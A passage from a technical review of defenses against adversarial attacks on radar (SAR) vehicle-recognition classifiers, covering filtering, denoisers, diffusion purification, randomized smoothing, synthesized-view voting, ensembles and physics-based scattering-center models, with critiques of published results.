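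But suppose the classifier's weights keep the same sign over areas much wider than the filter's window. The best perturbation is then smooth too, so the filter averages equal values and the score still falls by nearly 1.2. A small filter offers little protection against such a perturbation, whether or not the attacker designed it to get past the filter.

Filtering affects the vehicle in the same way. A single bright pixel keeps 20% of its brightness under this Gaussian filter and disappears under a 3 by 3 median filter, since eight of the nine values in the window are dark. Scattering centers usually cover more than one pixel, but the narrow ones lose much of their peak brightness, so two tanks that differ by a few small bright points may look more alike after filtering. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks and defenses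 for radar images, lists lower accuracy on clean images as the drawback of preprocessing.

Taking the logarithm of the image magnifies a given pixel change more in dark areas than in bright ones. A change of 0.005 shifts the logarithm by about 0.1 on a grass pixel of brightness 0.05, but by only 0.006 on a scattering center of brightness 0.8. A filter applied to the logarithmic image therefore acts on an attack concentrated in the background and the shadow, and nearly absent from the brightest parts of the vehicle.

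### Simple filters against five attacks

Peng and colleagues tested simple filters when they compared their reflector attack with attacks on pixels. They computed each attack on the unfiltered classifier, filtered the attacked chips and classified them again. The filter window was 3 by 3 pixels for A-ConvNet and 7 by 7 for the seven networks with enlarged inputs, so it covered nearly the same area of ground in both cases. The table gives mean fooling rates over the eight networks, in percent.

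| Attack | No filter | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, a small change to every pixel | 53.8 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| Sparse PGD, large changes to a few pixels | 80.4 | 39.8 | 0.2 |
| Sparse-RS, a random search for a few pixels | 63.4 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Three simulated reflectors | 87.2 | 70.4 | 62.7 |
| Speckle-variant attack | 85.6 | 83.4 | 77.0 |

The median filter nearly eliminated the sparse attacks. A changed pixel passes a 3 by 3 median filter only if at least five of the nine pixels in the window are changed, which rarely happens when the changes are scattered. The Gaussian filter did much worse against sparse PGD because averaging spreads a very bright pixel over its neighbors instead of discarding it.

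Reflectors survive a 3 by 3 median filter because their images are wide. Radar processing spreads even a point-like response over several pixels. In an 88 by 88 chip, 99% of the energy of one simulated reflector occupied 50 pixels on average, an area of about 7 by 7. The filter trims the edges of such a spot and keeps the middle. The most effective reflectors are also among the widest. In a run on 100 chips, single reflectors with length had a mean fooling rate of 57.5%, about 35 percentage points higher than point-like ones. A larger window would remove more of the reflectors, but it would also remove the vehicle's own scattering centers, which have the same shape.

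The speckle-variant attack, an earlier design from the same group, smooths the gradient with a 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel at each step. The accumulated perturbation consists of broad patches that are slightly brighter or darker than in the original image. Despite the attack's name, these patches are coarser than the grain that a despeckling filter removes, and a filter window of 3 or 7 pixels fits well inside them.

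However, some of the gap between PGD and reflectors comes from the size of the perturbations. Peng and colleagues set PGD's per-pixel limit to the average change from the reflectors, which was about 1.4/255 for three reflectors. Reflectors concentrate their change in a few pixels, so its L2 norm is much larger. On an 88 by 88 chip, the norm is about 3.6 for three reflectors and at most 0.5 for PGD. The speckle-variant attack was also allowed a larger change than PGD. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the sparse attacks also made large changes and the median filter still removed them.

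These results also qualify the claim in Gao and colleagues' review that preprocessing works well against perturbations with a limit on their squared size. The claim holds for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that alters the classification. The median filter cut DeepFool's fooling rate from 96.1% to 4.4% and Carlini-Wagner's from 99.8% to 1.1%. Chips that have barely crossed the boundary between classes are easy to push back, and even random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut Carlini-Wagner's rate to 19.3%. But the speckle-variant attack also has a squared-size limit, and it perturbed chips up to that limit instead of stopping at the boundary.

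The PGD figure is less reassuring than it looks. PGD's success without a filter again varied widely between networks, so the average describes few of them well. The perturbation budget was also small. Much of the adversarial training work uses a budget of 8/255, and in the linear example a filtered perturbation of that size does as much damage as an unfiltered one of about 1.6/255. In Peng and colleagues' test, unfiltered PGD with a budget slightly below 1.6/255 fooled the networks more than half the time on average.

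They did not report how the filters affected unaltered chips, but the table allows a guess. After a median filter removes a sparse attack, the chip is close to a filtered clean chip, and the networks misclassified only 0.1% to 0.2% of these attacked and filtered chips. Mild filtering therefore seems to have barely reduced accuracy here. However, these were easy chips that all eight networks had classified correctly, and a stronger filter would probably do more harm.

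### Denoisers trained with the recognizer

Training a denoiser to minimize pixel error does little to make it preserve the details that distinguish vehicles. Removing a faint scattering center that covers five pixels at a brightness of 0.2 adds only 0.2 to the total squared error. Removing speckle with a standard deviation of 0.05 from a whole 88 by 88 chip subtracts about 19, so the denoiser can lose the scattering center and still have a very low error.

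Joint training changes the incentive. If v is a noisy version of the chip x, D the denoiser and F the recognizer, a simple joint objective is

min E [ L(F(D(v)), y) + λ · ‖D(v) − x‖² ],

where the minimum is over the weights of both networks and λ sets how much image quality counts. The first term grows if the denoiser removes something that the recognizer needs. The recognizer also learns from denoised images, so it gets used to whatever the denoiser does to them.

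*Robust SAR Automatic Target Recognition Via Adversarial Learning* (Guo et al., 2021) combines denoising, feature extraction and classification in one framework. The title is a little misleading for readers interested in attacks, because "adversarial learning" here means training in which networks compete, and the noise is random corruption of the image, not a perturbation chosen to fool the recognizer.

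Good results on random noise are weak evidence that a denoiser will stop attacks. In the linear example, an attack shifted the score 88 times as far as random noise of the same size. A denoiser can handle random noise well without having been exposed to a pattern in which every pixel's change shifts the score in the same direction. The evidence is better that training against attacks helps with random noise. Gao and colleagues cite a study of SAR classifiers in which adversarial training also improved recognition under random noise and phase errors.

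One could train the denoiser on attacked images instead. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2024) describe an earlier network of this type in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*. The network was designed for remote-sensing scene classification, which labels a whole image by what it shows. Its loss compares the features and pixels of cleaned and original images. But they warn that defenses trained against particular attacks can fail against others.

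Part of the original argument for purification does not apply to each of these designs, because joint training requires retraining the recognizer and training on attacks requires knowing the attacks.

### Rebuilding the image with a generative model

A generative model learns to produce images that resemble its training set. If it is trained only on clean images, its output should look clean whatever the attacker did. A purifier uses such a model to generate a clean image guided by the attacked one, then passes the new image to the classifier.

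Several designs predate diffusion models. An autoencoder compresses the image to a short description and reconstructs it from that description, which ideally has no room for the perturbation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Defense-GAN uses the trained generator as a filter. For each attacked image x′, it searches for the list r that minimizes

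‖G(r) − x′‖²,

and passes G(r) to the classifier in place of x′. A faint perturbation drops out if the generator can't reproduce it.

However, the generator may also fail to reproduce the vehicle. Yu and colleagues point to unstable training and to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the variety in its training set. This could be serious for SAR because a vehicle's image changes so much with viewing angle. If the generator had never learned to produce the T-72 from one direction, the closest image it could produce might be of another tank.

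### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove noise in many small steps. To train one, the developer takes clean images, adds Gaussian noise and teaches a network to undo the noising. Each noising step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise, with a variance βₜ that follows a fixed schedule. The steps combine into a single formula:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · z, where aₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ).

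Here x₀ is the starting image and z is noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel. As t grows, aₜ falls toward zero and the image fades into pure noise.

Purification uses only the beginning of this process:

1. Take the image to be classified, x + δ, as x₀.
2. Choose a moderate noise level t and compute xₜ. With aₜ = 0.99, the image keeps 99.5% of its brightness and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times a perturbation of 8/255.
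3. Run the trained network backward from step t. At each step it estimates a slightly cleaner image, and the program draws the next image from a narrow Gaussian distribution around that estimate.
4. Stop at step zero and pass the result to the classifier.

The noise in step 2 helps by masking the perturbation, but it doesn't defeat the attack by itself. When Peng and colleagues added random noise to PGD images without denoising them, the mean fooling rate only fell from 53.8% to 49.4%. After noising, the attacked chip differs from the clean one by √aₜ · δ. If that difference is small compared with the noise, the denoiser processes the two chips in nearly the same way and moves both toward the clean images it has learned.

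The added noise must be strong enough to keep the perturbation from surviving, but not so strong that it covers details of the vehicle that the denoiser cannot reliably recover. Yu and colleagues automate the choice of noise level by ranking candidates with a version of the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and spread of features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. They needed only one diffusion model per dataset for seven different attacks, and they report better results than earlier purifiers on four remote-sensing datasets.

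SAR chips make this compromise harder. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation everywhere, so it masks dark areas first, including the radar shadow that outlines the vehicle. Added reflectors are an even bigger problem because three of them are about seven times as large in L2 norm as the PGD perturbation in the filter test. Masking them equally well takes noise with roughly seven times the standard deviation, which would also hide the vehicle's own scattering centers.

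Unlike a median filter, a diffusion model learns what whole vehicles look like, so it could in principle remove a bright point that none of the training vehicles has in that place. It may also handle smooth perturbations better than simple filters do. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, found purification effective against distortions ranging from broad, slow variations to fine detail. Their work concerns general computer vision, and a broad distortion of a photograph is only loosely comparable to a reflector on a tank.

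Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) note in *MimicDiffusion* that the perturbation also affects how a diffusion-based purifier denoises, because the diffusion model is itself a neural network that receives the perturbed image, and that an attacker who can compute gradients through the purifier may exploit this. According to *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, traces of the attack that remain in the pixels after purification can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. The framework it proposes therefore cleans the classifier's internal features as well as the image, without retraining the classifier.

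Diffusion also adds processing time to every image. Fifty denoising steps require fifty passes through a network that may well be larger than the classifier. This could rule out diffusion for a small satellite that classifies chips on board.

### Tests on radar images

Published work has tested purifiers on SAR chips much less thoroughly than adversarial training. The preprocessing defenses that Gao and colleagues describe come from general computer vision. One deletes random pixels and fills the gaps with a reconstruction network, and another passes the image through a network that increases its resolution. A third reduces every pixel to black or white, which works on handwritten digits but poorly on larger images with several channels. It would suit SAR badly because the relative brightness of scattering centers helps to identify a vehicle. A fourth computes wavelet and cosine features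 and classifies them with a support vector machine. This older method avoids attacks computed on deep networks mainly because it doesn't use a deep network.

Their table of defenses with tests on radar data contains no purifier. Its two input-side entries are both forms of contrastive pretraining, the family that includes UACL, and one of them used UC-Merced, a collection of aerial photographs. The diffusion purifiers for remote sensing are for other tasks. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on scene classification and on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel by land cover or object type, and the dual-domain framework is also for scenes. A land-use scene has texture across the whole image, while the evidence in a SAR chip is in a few bright points and a shadow.

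*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) is an exception. It reconstructs MSTAR chips with guidance from their scattering centers, so it relies on radar physics as well as cleaning. MSTAR is small for a purifier that learns only from images, with fewer than 300 training views of each vehicle. Unlabeled chips from other radars could enlarge the training set, but differences in resolution, wavelength and processing would change what the purifier learns to treat as clean.

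## The case for voting over many altered copies of the image

Purification produces one cleaned image, and its designers can test it only against attacks they know about. A voting defense makes many altered copies of the image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. If the alteration is random noise of known strength, a short proof gives a perturbation size below which no attack, known or unknown, can change that answer. The adversarial training and purification methods described so far have no such proof.

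SAR researchers already classify altered copies of an image for reasons other than adversarial defense. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), a paper on training classifiers with simulated radar images, uses this technique, which it calls test-time data augmentation.

### Randomized smoothing

The version with a proof is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier g:

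g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + z) = c),

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Suppose the base classifier assigns the top class to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

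The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the observed vote. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖. All we know is that f gives the right class on a share p of the original cloud. The attacker does best if the wrong answers all lie on the side toward which the cloud moves, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For a share p of the cloud to lie in front of it, the boundary must be at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the share with the right answer is

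Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. A real network is probably less badly arranged than this, so the smoothed classifier may resist larger perturbations too, but the vote share alone can't prove it.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier f, so it applies to a network of any size or design. But smoothing doesn't make a weak classifier strong. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear two-class classifier returns the same classifier, because the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it. In that case, the vote only measures how far the image is from the decision boundary.

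### The radius on a radar chip

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.01 × 2.33, or about 0.023. Changing every pixel of a 128 by 128 chip by 0.001, about a quarter of one gray level in an 8-bit image, gives a perturbation with a norm of 0.001 × √16,384 = 0.128. This is more than five times the radius, so it falls outside the guarantee. A change of about 6/255 to a single pixel would be covered.

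More noise gives a larger radius if the vote share stays high. At p = 0.99, covering the change of 0.001 per pixel takes σ = 0.055, about the natural fluctuation of the grass in the earlier speckle example. But a budget of 8/255 per pixel, common in adversarial training, allows a norm of 4.0 on the same chip and would need σ = 1.7, which is more than the whole brightness range. The three simulated reflectors in Peng and colleagues' tests had a norm of about 3.6 and would need nearly as much noise. *GSmooth* (2022), a paper on extending smoothing to other kinds of change, notes that randomized smoothing has this problem with per-pixel limits in general, because the norm they allow grows with the number of pixels. Cropping the chip tightly around the vehicle helps a little.

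On photographs, accuracy drops quickly as the radius grows. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet photographs within a radius of 0.5, but only 12% within a radius of 3.0. Accuracy on clean images was 67% in the first case and 44% in the second.

The vote share is also only an estimate, because it comes from a finite number of noisy copies. If 100 copies out of 100 get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which limits the certified radius to 1.5σ. A radius of 4σ requires about 100,000 copies, and certifying one ImageNet photograph with that many took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Users who only want the answer can skip the certificate and vote over 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds.

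High certified robustness doesn't necessarily give the best protection in practice. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer attacked smoothed classifiers with black-box methods in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022). They found that the settings that stop such attacks while preserving accuracy differ a lot from those that give high certified robustness.

### The base classifier has to tolerate noise

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 on a 128 by 128 chip has a norm of about 1.28, some 55 times the radius in the example, so nearly all the noisy copies are far from the original chip. A network trained only on clean chips may misclassify these copies, which would make the vote wrong even without an attack. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with the same noise they use in the vote.

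Voting over many altered copies seems feasible for SAR. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) adds Gaussian noise when training on simulated chips. It reports that an earlier group improved accuracy on measured chips the same way, because the noise kept the network from learning the background.

A developer who can't retrain the classifier can put a denoiser in front of it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this arrangement. The guarantee still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network. Certified accuracy almost matched noise training when the developers could use the classifier's internals to train the denoiser, but not when they could only query the classifier.

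The denoiser can be a diffusion model like those used for purification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes how to match the diffusion model to the noise added to the image. The program adds noise of strength σ, then runs the model from the step t at which the model's own noise is equally strong. In the previous section's notation, this is the step where (1 − aₜ)/aₜ = σ². Removing the noise in many small steps is slow and lets errors build up.

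*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) combines smoothing with a low-pass filter for networks that identify the modulation of radio signals. If the filter is applied after the noise, the certified radius R stays the same. If it is applied before the noise, the radius is R/K, where K is the largest factor by which the filter can increase the distance between two inputs. An averaging filter has K of at most 1, so blurring a chip before adding the noise would not reduce the radius, although it could remove the vehicle's smaller scattering centers.

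### Voting over synthesized radar views

Gaussian noise produces images that no radar would record. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, by Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), replaces the noisy copies with synthetic images of the same vehicle from other directions. They call this semantic smoothing because each copy should keep the image's meaning, which is the vehicle's class, while its pixels change completely.

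To make one view, the program picks a target azimuth and elevation at random from the angles in the training data. A first network uses the chip and the angles from which the radar recorded it to build a three-dimensional grid of features. The program casts rays through this grid from the target direction, and a small network computes a density and a list of features at each point along a ray. Summing these along each ray produces a feature image of the vehicle from the new direction. A diffusion model then starts from pure noise and denoises it into a SAR chip, guided by the feature image and the target angles. The classifier labels each synthetic chip, and the majority label becomes the final prediction.

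Diffusion purification keeps most of the attacked image and adds a moderate amount of noise to it. Here, the attacked pixels can affect the output only through the feature grid.

Brignac and colleagues tested the method on what they describe as 500 MSTAR chips, 50 from each of ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Gaussian columns show the accuracy from voting over 100 noisy copies of each chip.

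| Attack | No defense | Gaussian, σ = 0.002 | Gaussian, σ = 0.01 | One view | Five views | Ten views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 99.45 | 28.91 | 85.09 | 92.36 | 94.72 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 12.00 | 83.45 | 91.63 | 94.36 |
| PGD, ε = 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.91 | 82.36 | 91.81 | 94.18 |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 44.04 | 59.63 | 24.06 | 82.90 | 90.90 | 95.45 |
| OTSA, one reflector | 59.19 | 62.91 | 14.18 | 82.45 | 87.45 | 90.90 |
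| OTSA, three reflectors | 30.51 | 27.64 | 7.09 | 75.27 | 84.54 | 85.63 |
| SMGAA, one reflector | 53.94 | 60.27 | 12.18 | 81.45 | 86.00 | 91.63 |

With two or three SMGAA reflectors, accuracy rose from about 30% without a defense to between 86% and 93% with five or ten views. However, Brignac and colleagues did not test attacks that take the defense into account, leaving them for future work.

Most of the gain comes from the synthesis rather than the vote. Under PGD at ε = 0.005, a single synthetic view raised accuracy from 0% to 82%, and nine more added 12 points. On clean chips, each view was right 85% of the time. If the views failed independently, a majority vote of ten would be right about 99% of the time, but the measured accuracy was 94.72%, so some chips must repeatedly produce wrong views. With three OTSA reflectors, the ten-view vote was 9 points less accurate than on clean chips,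 so part of the reflectors' effect carries over from view to view.

A likely reason is that the view model has to recognize the vehicle before it can draw it. The chip contains almost no information about the side that faced away from the radar, so to generate a view from behind, the model must rely on what it learned about that type of vehicle in training. If the feature grid suggests the wrong tank, every view may show that tank.

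### How far to trust the comparison

Brignac and colleagues do not state whether they kept the test chips out of the view model's training data, which matters because view models easily memorize small radar datasets. In *SAR-DisentDM*, Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute "severe azimuth overfitting" in generative models to scarce data and the sensitivity of SAR images to direction. The view model in semantic smoothing also receives the true recording angles of each chip. If it had trained on the test chips, it might recognize some of them from those angles alone and generate the right vehicle regardless of what the attacker did to the pixels. A test on held-out chips, or better, on a different vehicle of the same type, would show whether the defense relies on this memorization.

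MSTAR's files list the angles because the experimenters knew how each vehicle was parked. A radar operator knows where the aircraft is but usually not which way an unknown vehicle is facing, and would have to estimate the vehicle's direction from an image that may have been adversarially perturbed.

Other work suggests that synthetic views can be good but are hard to get right. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiff-SAR*, used 3D models of vehicles to help fill in missing viewing directions for five MSTAR vehicle classes. Their images had a structural similarity of 0.878 to the real ones, where 1 means identical. Rahimi and Yu (2026), in *Noise-Tolerant Novel-View SAR Synthesis via Denoising Diffusion*, say that existing methods struggle with speckle and varying brightness. They tested whether a vehicle keeps its identity from view to view, using targets both in and outside the training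 data.

This experiment was not a fair test of Gaussian smoothing. Brignac and colleagues describe the classifier as pretrained and mention no training on noise, which randomized smoothing needs to work. The drop to 28.91% at σ = 0.01 also seems to reflect a classifier that is unusually sensitive to noise. With noise of the same strength, Peng and colleagues' undefended networks still classified about 81% of chips correctly, even after a Carlini-Wagner attack. At σ = 0.002, the noise is too weak, at less than one gray level. Accuracy under PGD stayed at 45.09% when the number of noisy copies rose from one to ten, so the copies nearly always get the same label.

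It is therefore hard to see how that setting could raise clean accuracy from 90.00% to 99.45%, and the paper doesn't explain it. The percentages also don't quite fit 500 chips. Most of the defended scores correspond to whole numbers of chips out of 550, and the undefended scores under attack to whole numbers out of 495, which is 90% of 550. The undefended column may count only chips that the classifier got right before the attack. These discrepancies couldn't explain a rise from 0% to 94%, but because of them, differences of a few points between columns mean little.

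Semantic smoothing also requires a lot of computation. Each view takes one run of the generator and one of the classifier, so ten views take ten times as much computation as one. Brignac and colleagues don't report the running time in seconds. If the diffusion model takes fifty steps per view, a ten-view vote needs five hundred passes through it for every chip.

### Whether the guarantee carries over to synthesized views

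The proof for Gaussian noise does not extend to semantic smoothing, and Brignac and colleagues do not claim that it does. That proof works because a perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies without changing its shape. In semantic smoothing, the viewing angle is chosen at random, and the perturbation changes the image the generator produces at every angle in a way that no formula describes.

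Existing certificates for transformations do not protect against altered pixels or an added reflector. *TSS* (2020) adds Gaussian noise to the parameters of a transformation, such as an angle, and proves that the answer stays the same if an attacker shifts those parameters by a limited amount. Applied to radar views, this could at best show that the answer survives a small change in viewing direction. *GSmooth* notes that earlier certificates of this kind cover only simple transformations that are easy to analyze, such as shifting or rotating an image, and a diffusion model is far more complex than these.

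Adding Gaussian noise to the chip before synthesis would restore a guarantee. The theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so the generator and classifier together would qualify. The radius would still be σ · Φ⁻¹(p), as small as before for a given σ, and the generator would have to work from noisy chips.

### Voting over different networks

An ensemble leaves the image unaltered and combines the outputs of several networks. An attack computed on one network often fails on another, as Peng and colleagues' reflectors usually did. Attacks transfer poorly between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image from the first layer, so *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement of UAV-Oriented Automatic Image Recognition* (2023) combines the two. It found that the combination worked about as well as three other defenses on optical and SAR images and needed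 no retraining.

*Entropy-Based Bayesian Model Averaging for Enhancing Classification Resilience Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Oveis, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tests an ensemble of four networks on MSTAR. The networks are MobileNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, all pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned on radar chips. For each chip, the method computes the entropy H of each network's output, which is 0 when the network assigns all probability to one class and 2.3 when it spreads probability evenly over ten. It then weights each network in proportion to exp(−H), so a fully confident network gets ten times the weight of one that rates all ten classes equally likely.

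They computed FGSM perturbations on a fifth, simpler network, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 46% at ε = 0.02. The other four lost less accuracy, and the ensemble was the most accurate at every perturbation level. The paper plots the ensemble's accuracy without listing the values, which makes it hard to compare with other defenses. The test is also easy, because the attack takes only one step and targets a network outside the ensemble.

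The weighting rule may be a weakness against stronger attacks, because undefended networks are often very confident when they are wrong, as ResNet18 was in Xu and colleagues' tests. Suppose an attack makes one of the four networks give 100% to the wrong class, while the other three give 70% to the right class and 30% to the wrong one. A plain average favors the right class by 52.5% to 47.5%, but the entropy-weighted average favors the wrong class by 57% to 43%.

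## The case for building radar physics into the model

The networks in an ensemble may fail on different chips, but each can still rely on any pixel pattern that separates the training classes, including patterns that no vehicle could produce. Physics-based defenses limit this by tying the classifier to the target's scattering centers. Radar engineers knew how corners, plates and edges scatter radar waves before deep learning, so the network doesn't have to learn all of this from fewer than 3,000 chips.

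An attacker can change 7,744 pixel values in an 88 by 88 chip, but a classifier that used only fitted scattering centers would have far fewer inputs. Ten centers with seven parameters each give 70 numbers, and most pixel patterns barely affect them. To measure a center's strength, a fitting program in effect multiplies the image by the center's expected response, pixel by pixel, and sums the products. Three simulated reflectors in Peng and colleagues' tests had an L2 norm of about 3.6, so a single reflector has a norm of about 2.1, nearly all of it within 50 pixels. A perturbation of 8/255 per pixel can change the reflector's measured strength by at most 0.031 × √50, or 0.22, which is about 11%. A perturbation unrelated to the response's shape changes it by about 1.5%. Neither would remove a strong corner from the list of centers or add a convincing false one, although faint centers are easier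 to disturb.

*Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) bases a similar argument on how experts read SAR images. Experts identify a target mainly by how it scatters the radar signal, and they disregard clutter and speckle. A network that compresses the image in the same way should need fewer parameters and less training data. But most physics-based networks also use the image itself, so pixel attacks can still affect them.

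### Fitting scattering centers to a chip

Extraction runs the scattering center formula in reverse. It looks for the parameters Θ of a set of centers whose summed response E comes closest to the recorded data S:

Θ̂ = arg min ‖S(f, φ) − E(f, φ; Θ)‖₂,

where f is frequency and φ is the angle from which the radar looks. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition*, solve this with orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds the list one center at a time:

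1. Compute the responses of many candidate centers with different positions, lengths and orientations.
2. Find the candidate that best matches the data and add it to the list.
3. Refit the amplitudes of all the listed centers together, then subtract their summed response from the data.
4. Repeat with what remains until the list is long enough or little energy is left.

The fitted values of α and L indicate the type of structure. A three-plate corner has α = 1 and L = 0, a two-plate corner has α = 1 and L > 0, and a straight edge facing the radar has α = 0 and L > 0. On MSTAR, this identification is fragile because speckle can easily hide α's small effect on the image, so position and amplitude are safer to rely on.

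Fitting the scattering centers requires the complex image because phase carries information about position, but the pixel attacks in this literature change the magnitude image after the phase has been discarded. If an experimenter fits the centers once on the recorded data and then attacks only the magnitude chip, the network still receives physical information that the attack never changed. A fair test requires fitting the centers again after the attack. Huang and colleagues published their fitted centers so that others could compare methods on the same physical information. This helps with comparisons on clean images, but it also makes it easier to skip the refitting in attack tests.

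### Scattering centers as a second input

The simplest design gives the network two streams, one for the image and one for the scattering centers, and combines them before the final classification. According to Xing and Zhang's Chinese-language review of the approach, *融合电磁散射特征的SAR目标识别方法综述*, the first of these fusion networks was FEC, from 2021. FEC groups similar scattering centers and counts how many from each group a chip contains, which turns a list of varying length into a fixed-length list of counts.

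Later designs keep more of the geometry. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) treats the scattering centers as nodes in a graph, so the network can also use the relations between them. *LDSF* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines local scattering features with global visual ones in a network small enough for limited hardware. *Bidirectional Interaction Fusion Network based on EC-Maps and SAR Images* (Hui, Liu and colleagues) uses the scattering model to draw a second image, because a list of parameters is hard to combine directly with an image.

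Xing and Zhang's review describes scattering features as robust to noise and unaffected by viewing direction and resolution. That is a fair description of a single corner's geometry while the radar can see it, but corners appear and disappear as the viewing direction changes, so the set of visible corners is less stable. The review also notes that methods based on scattering features alone are slow, hard to design and less accurate than neural networks.

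Adding a physics stream does not protect the image stream from attack. Suppose the final score is the sum of an image score and a physics score. The pixel attack in the earlier linear example still lowers the image score by 1.2, so the physics stream prevents an error only if it adds a large enough margin for the right class. Adding a physics stream can also make the classifier less accurate. Huang and colleagues rebuilt three fusion networks and gave them all the same fitted centers. With 90% of the usual training chips, FEC reached 92.3% accuracy on the standard test and A-ConvNet reached 87.0%. With 30% of the chips, FEC reached 68.4% and A-ConvNet 87.7%.

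### Scattering centers as a guide for attention

Huang and colleagues' own method, Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention (PIHA), uses the fitted centers to determine which of the network's features count most. Attention here means multiplying features by weights that depend on the image.

PIHA first groups the scattering centers by their fitted parameters, using four groups in the main experiments. Each group represents one component of the vehicle, and PIHA draws each component as a separate image. The network then splits its feature channels into the same number of groups and multiplies each channel group by a map computed from one component image, so that each channel group responds mostly to one part of the vehicle.

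Next, PIHA computes a weight for each channel from its average response, counting only places where the response is at least 0.05. An ordinary average would mostly measure the ground, since a tank about 35 by 17 pixels in size fills less than 4% of a 128 by 128 chip. A softmax function makes the weights of corresponding channels add up to one across the components. Finally, PIHA adds the result P to the output D of an ordinary attention module that learns its weights from the image alone:

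F = D + P.

The sum is a safeguard for cases where the fitted scattering centers carry little useful information. The physics weights should then be nearly even, and the learned module D should dominate. However, D also lets an attacker influence the model with pixel changes that match no scattering center.

Closing that path has mixed effects. When Huang and colleagues removed D, DenseNet121's accuracy on the standard test fell to 78.9%, compared with 95.4% for the same network with no attention at all. A-ConvNet did better with physics attention alone than with none, at 91.0% compared with 87.0%. (Both networks still computed their features from the raw image, so even this version isn't limited to the scattering centers.)

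Huang and colleagues tested PIHA with a stricter protocol than the usual MSTAR experiment. They trained each network only on chips taken at 17 degrees, then ran it on three test sets. The first contained the same vehicles at 15 degrees, and the second added four physical vehicles, two BMP-2s and two T-72s. The third contained three types of vehicle at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over five runs, without and with PIHA.

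| Network and share of training chips | Same vehicles | With added vehicles | Steeper angles included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet, 90% | 86.95 → 94.96 | 84.51 → 93.02 | 57.16 → 57.91 |
| A-ConvNet, 10% | 72.02 → 76.11 | 64.76 → 69.60 | 52.71 → 53.22 |
| DenseNet121, 90% | 95.37 → 97.41 | 91.73 → 94.40 | 60.37 → 62.07 |
| DenseNet121, 10% | 65.58 → 71.97 | 59.32 → 65.89 | 56.63 → 53.87 |

PIHA helped with unfamiliar vehicles and scarce data, but hardly at all with steeper angles. The A-ConvNet baseline was unusually low and varied by almost 6 points between runs. Huang and colleagues trained without random crops or other data augmentation. They report 99.25% for A-ConvNet under the conventional protocol.

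Much of the gain may come from directing the network to the bright parts of the vehicle rather than from the scattering formula. One variant skipped the fit and grouped pixels of the ordinary magnitude image by brightness and location. With 90% of the training chips, DenseNet121 then scored 96.50%, 92.76% and 63.13% on the three test sets, close to the full method and slightly better on the last.

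None of these tests includes an adversarial attack. A new vehicle or a steeper angle changes the image without targeting the classifier's weaknesses, whereas an attacker searches for them. One kind of robustness can also improve without the other. Xu and colleagues' adversarial training greatly improved ResNet18's accuracy on PGD images but not its tolerance of random changes. Other physics-based work tests different conditions. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features*, for instance, deals with wrong labels in the training data. It uses each sample's loss to separate probably correct labels from probably wrong ones, which does not address attacks on the finished classifier.

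### Scattering centers as a constraint on reconstruction

*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition*, published in *Signal Processing* in February 2026, presents SGCIF-VAE, a purifier designed from the start to counter attacks. The network uses the strong scattering points to determine what the reconstructed chip should contain.

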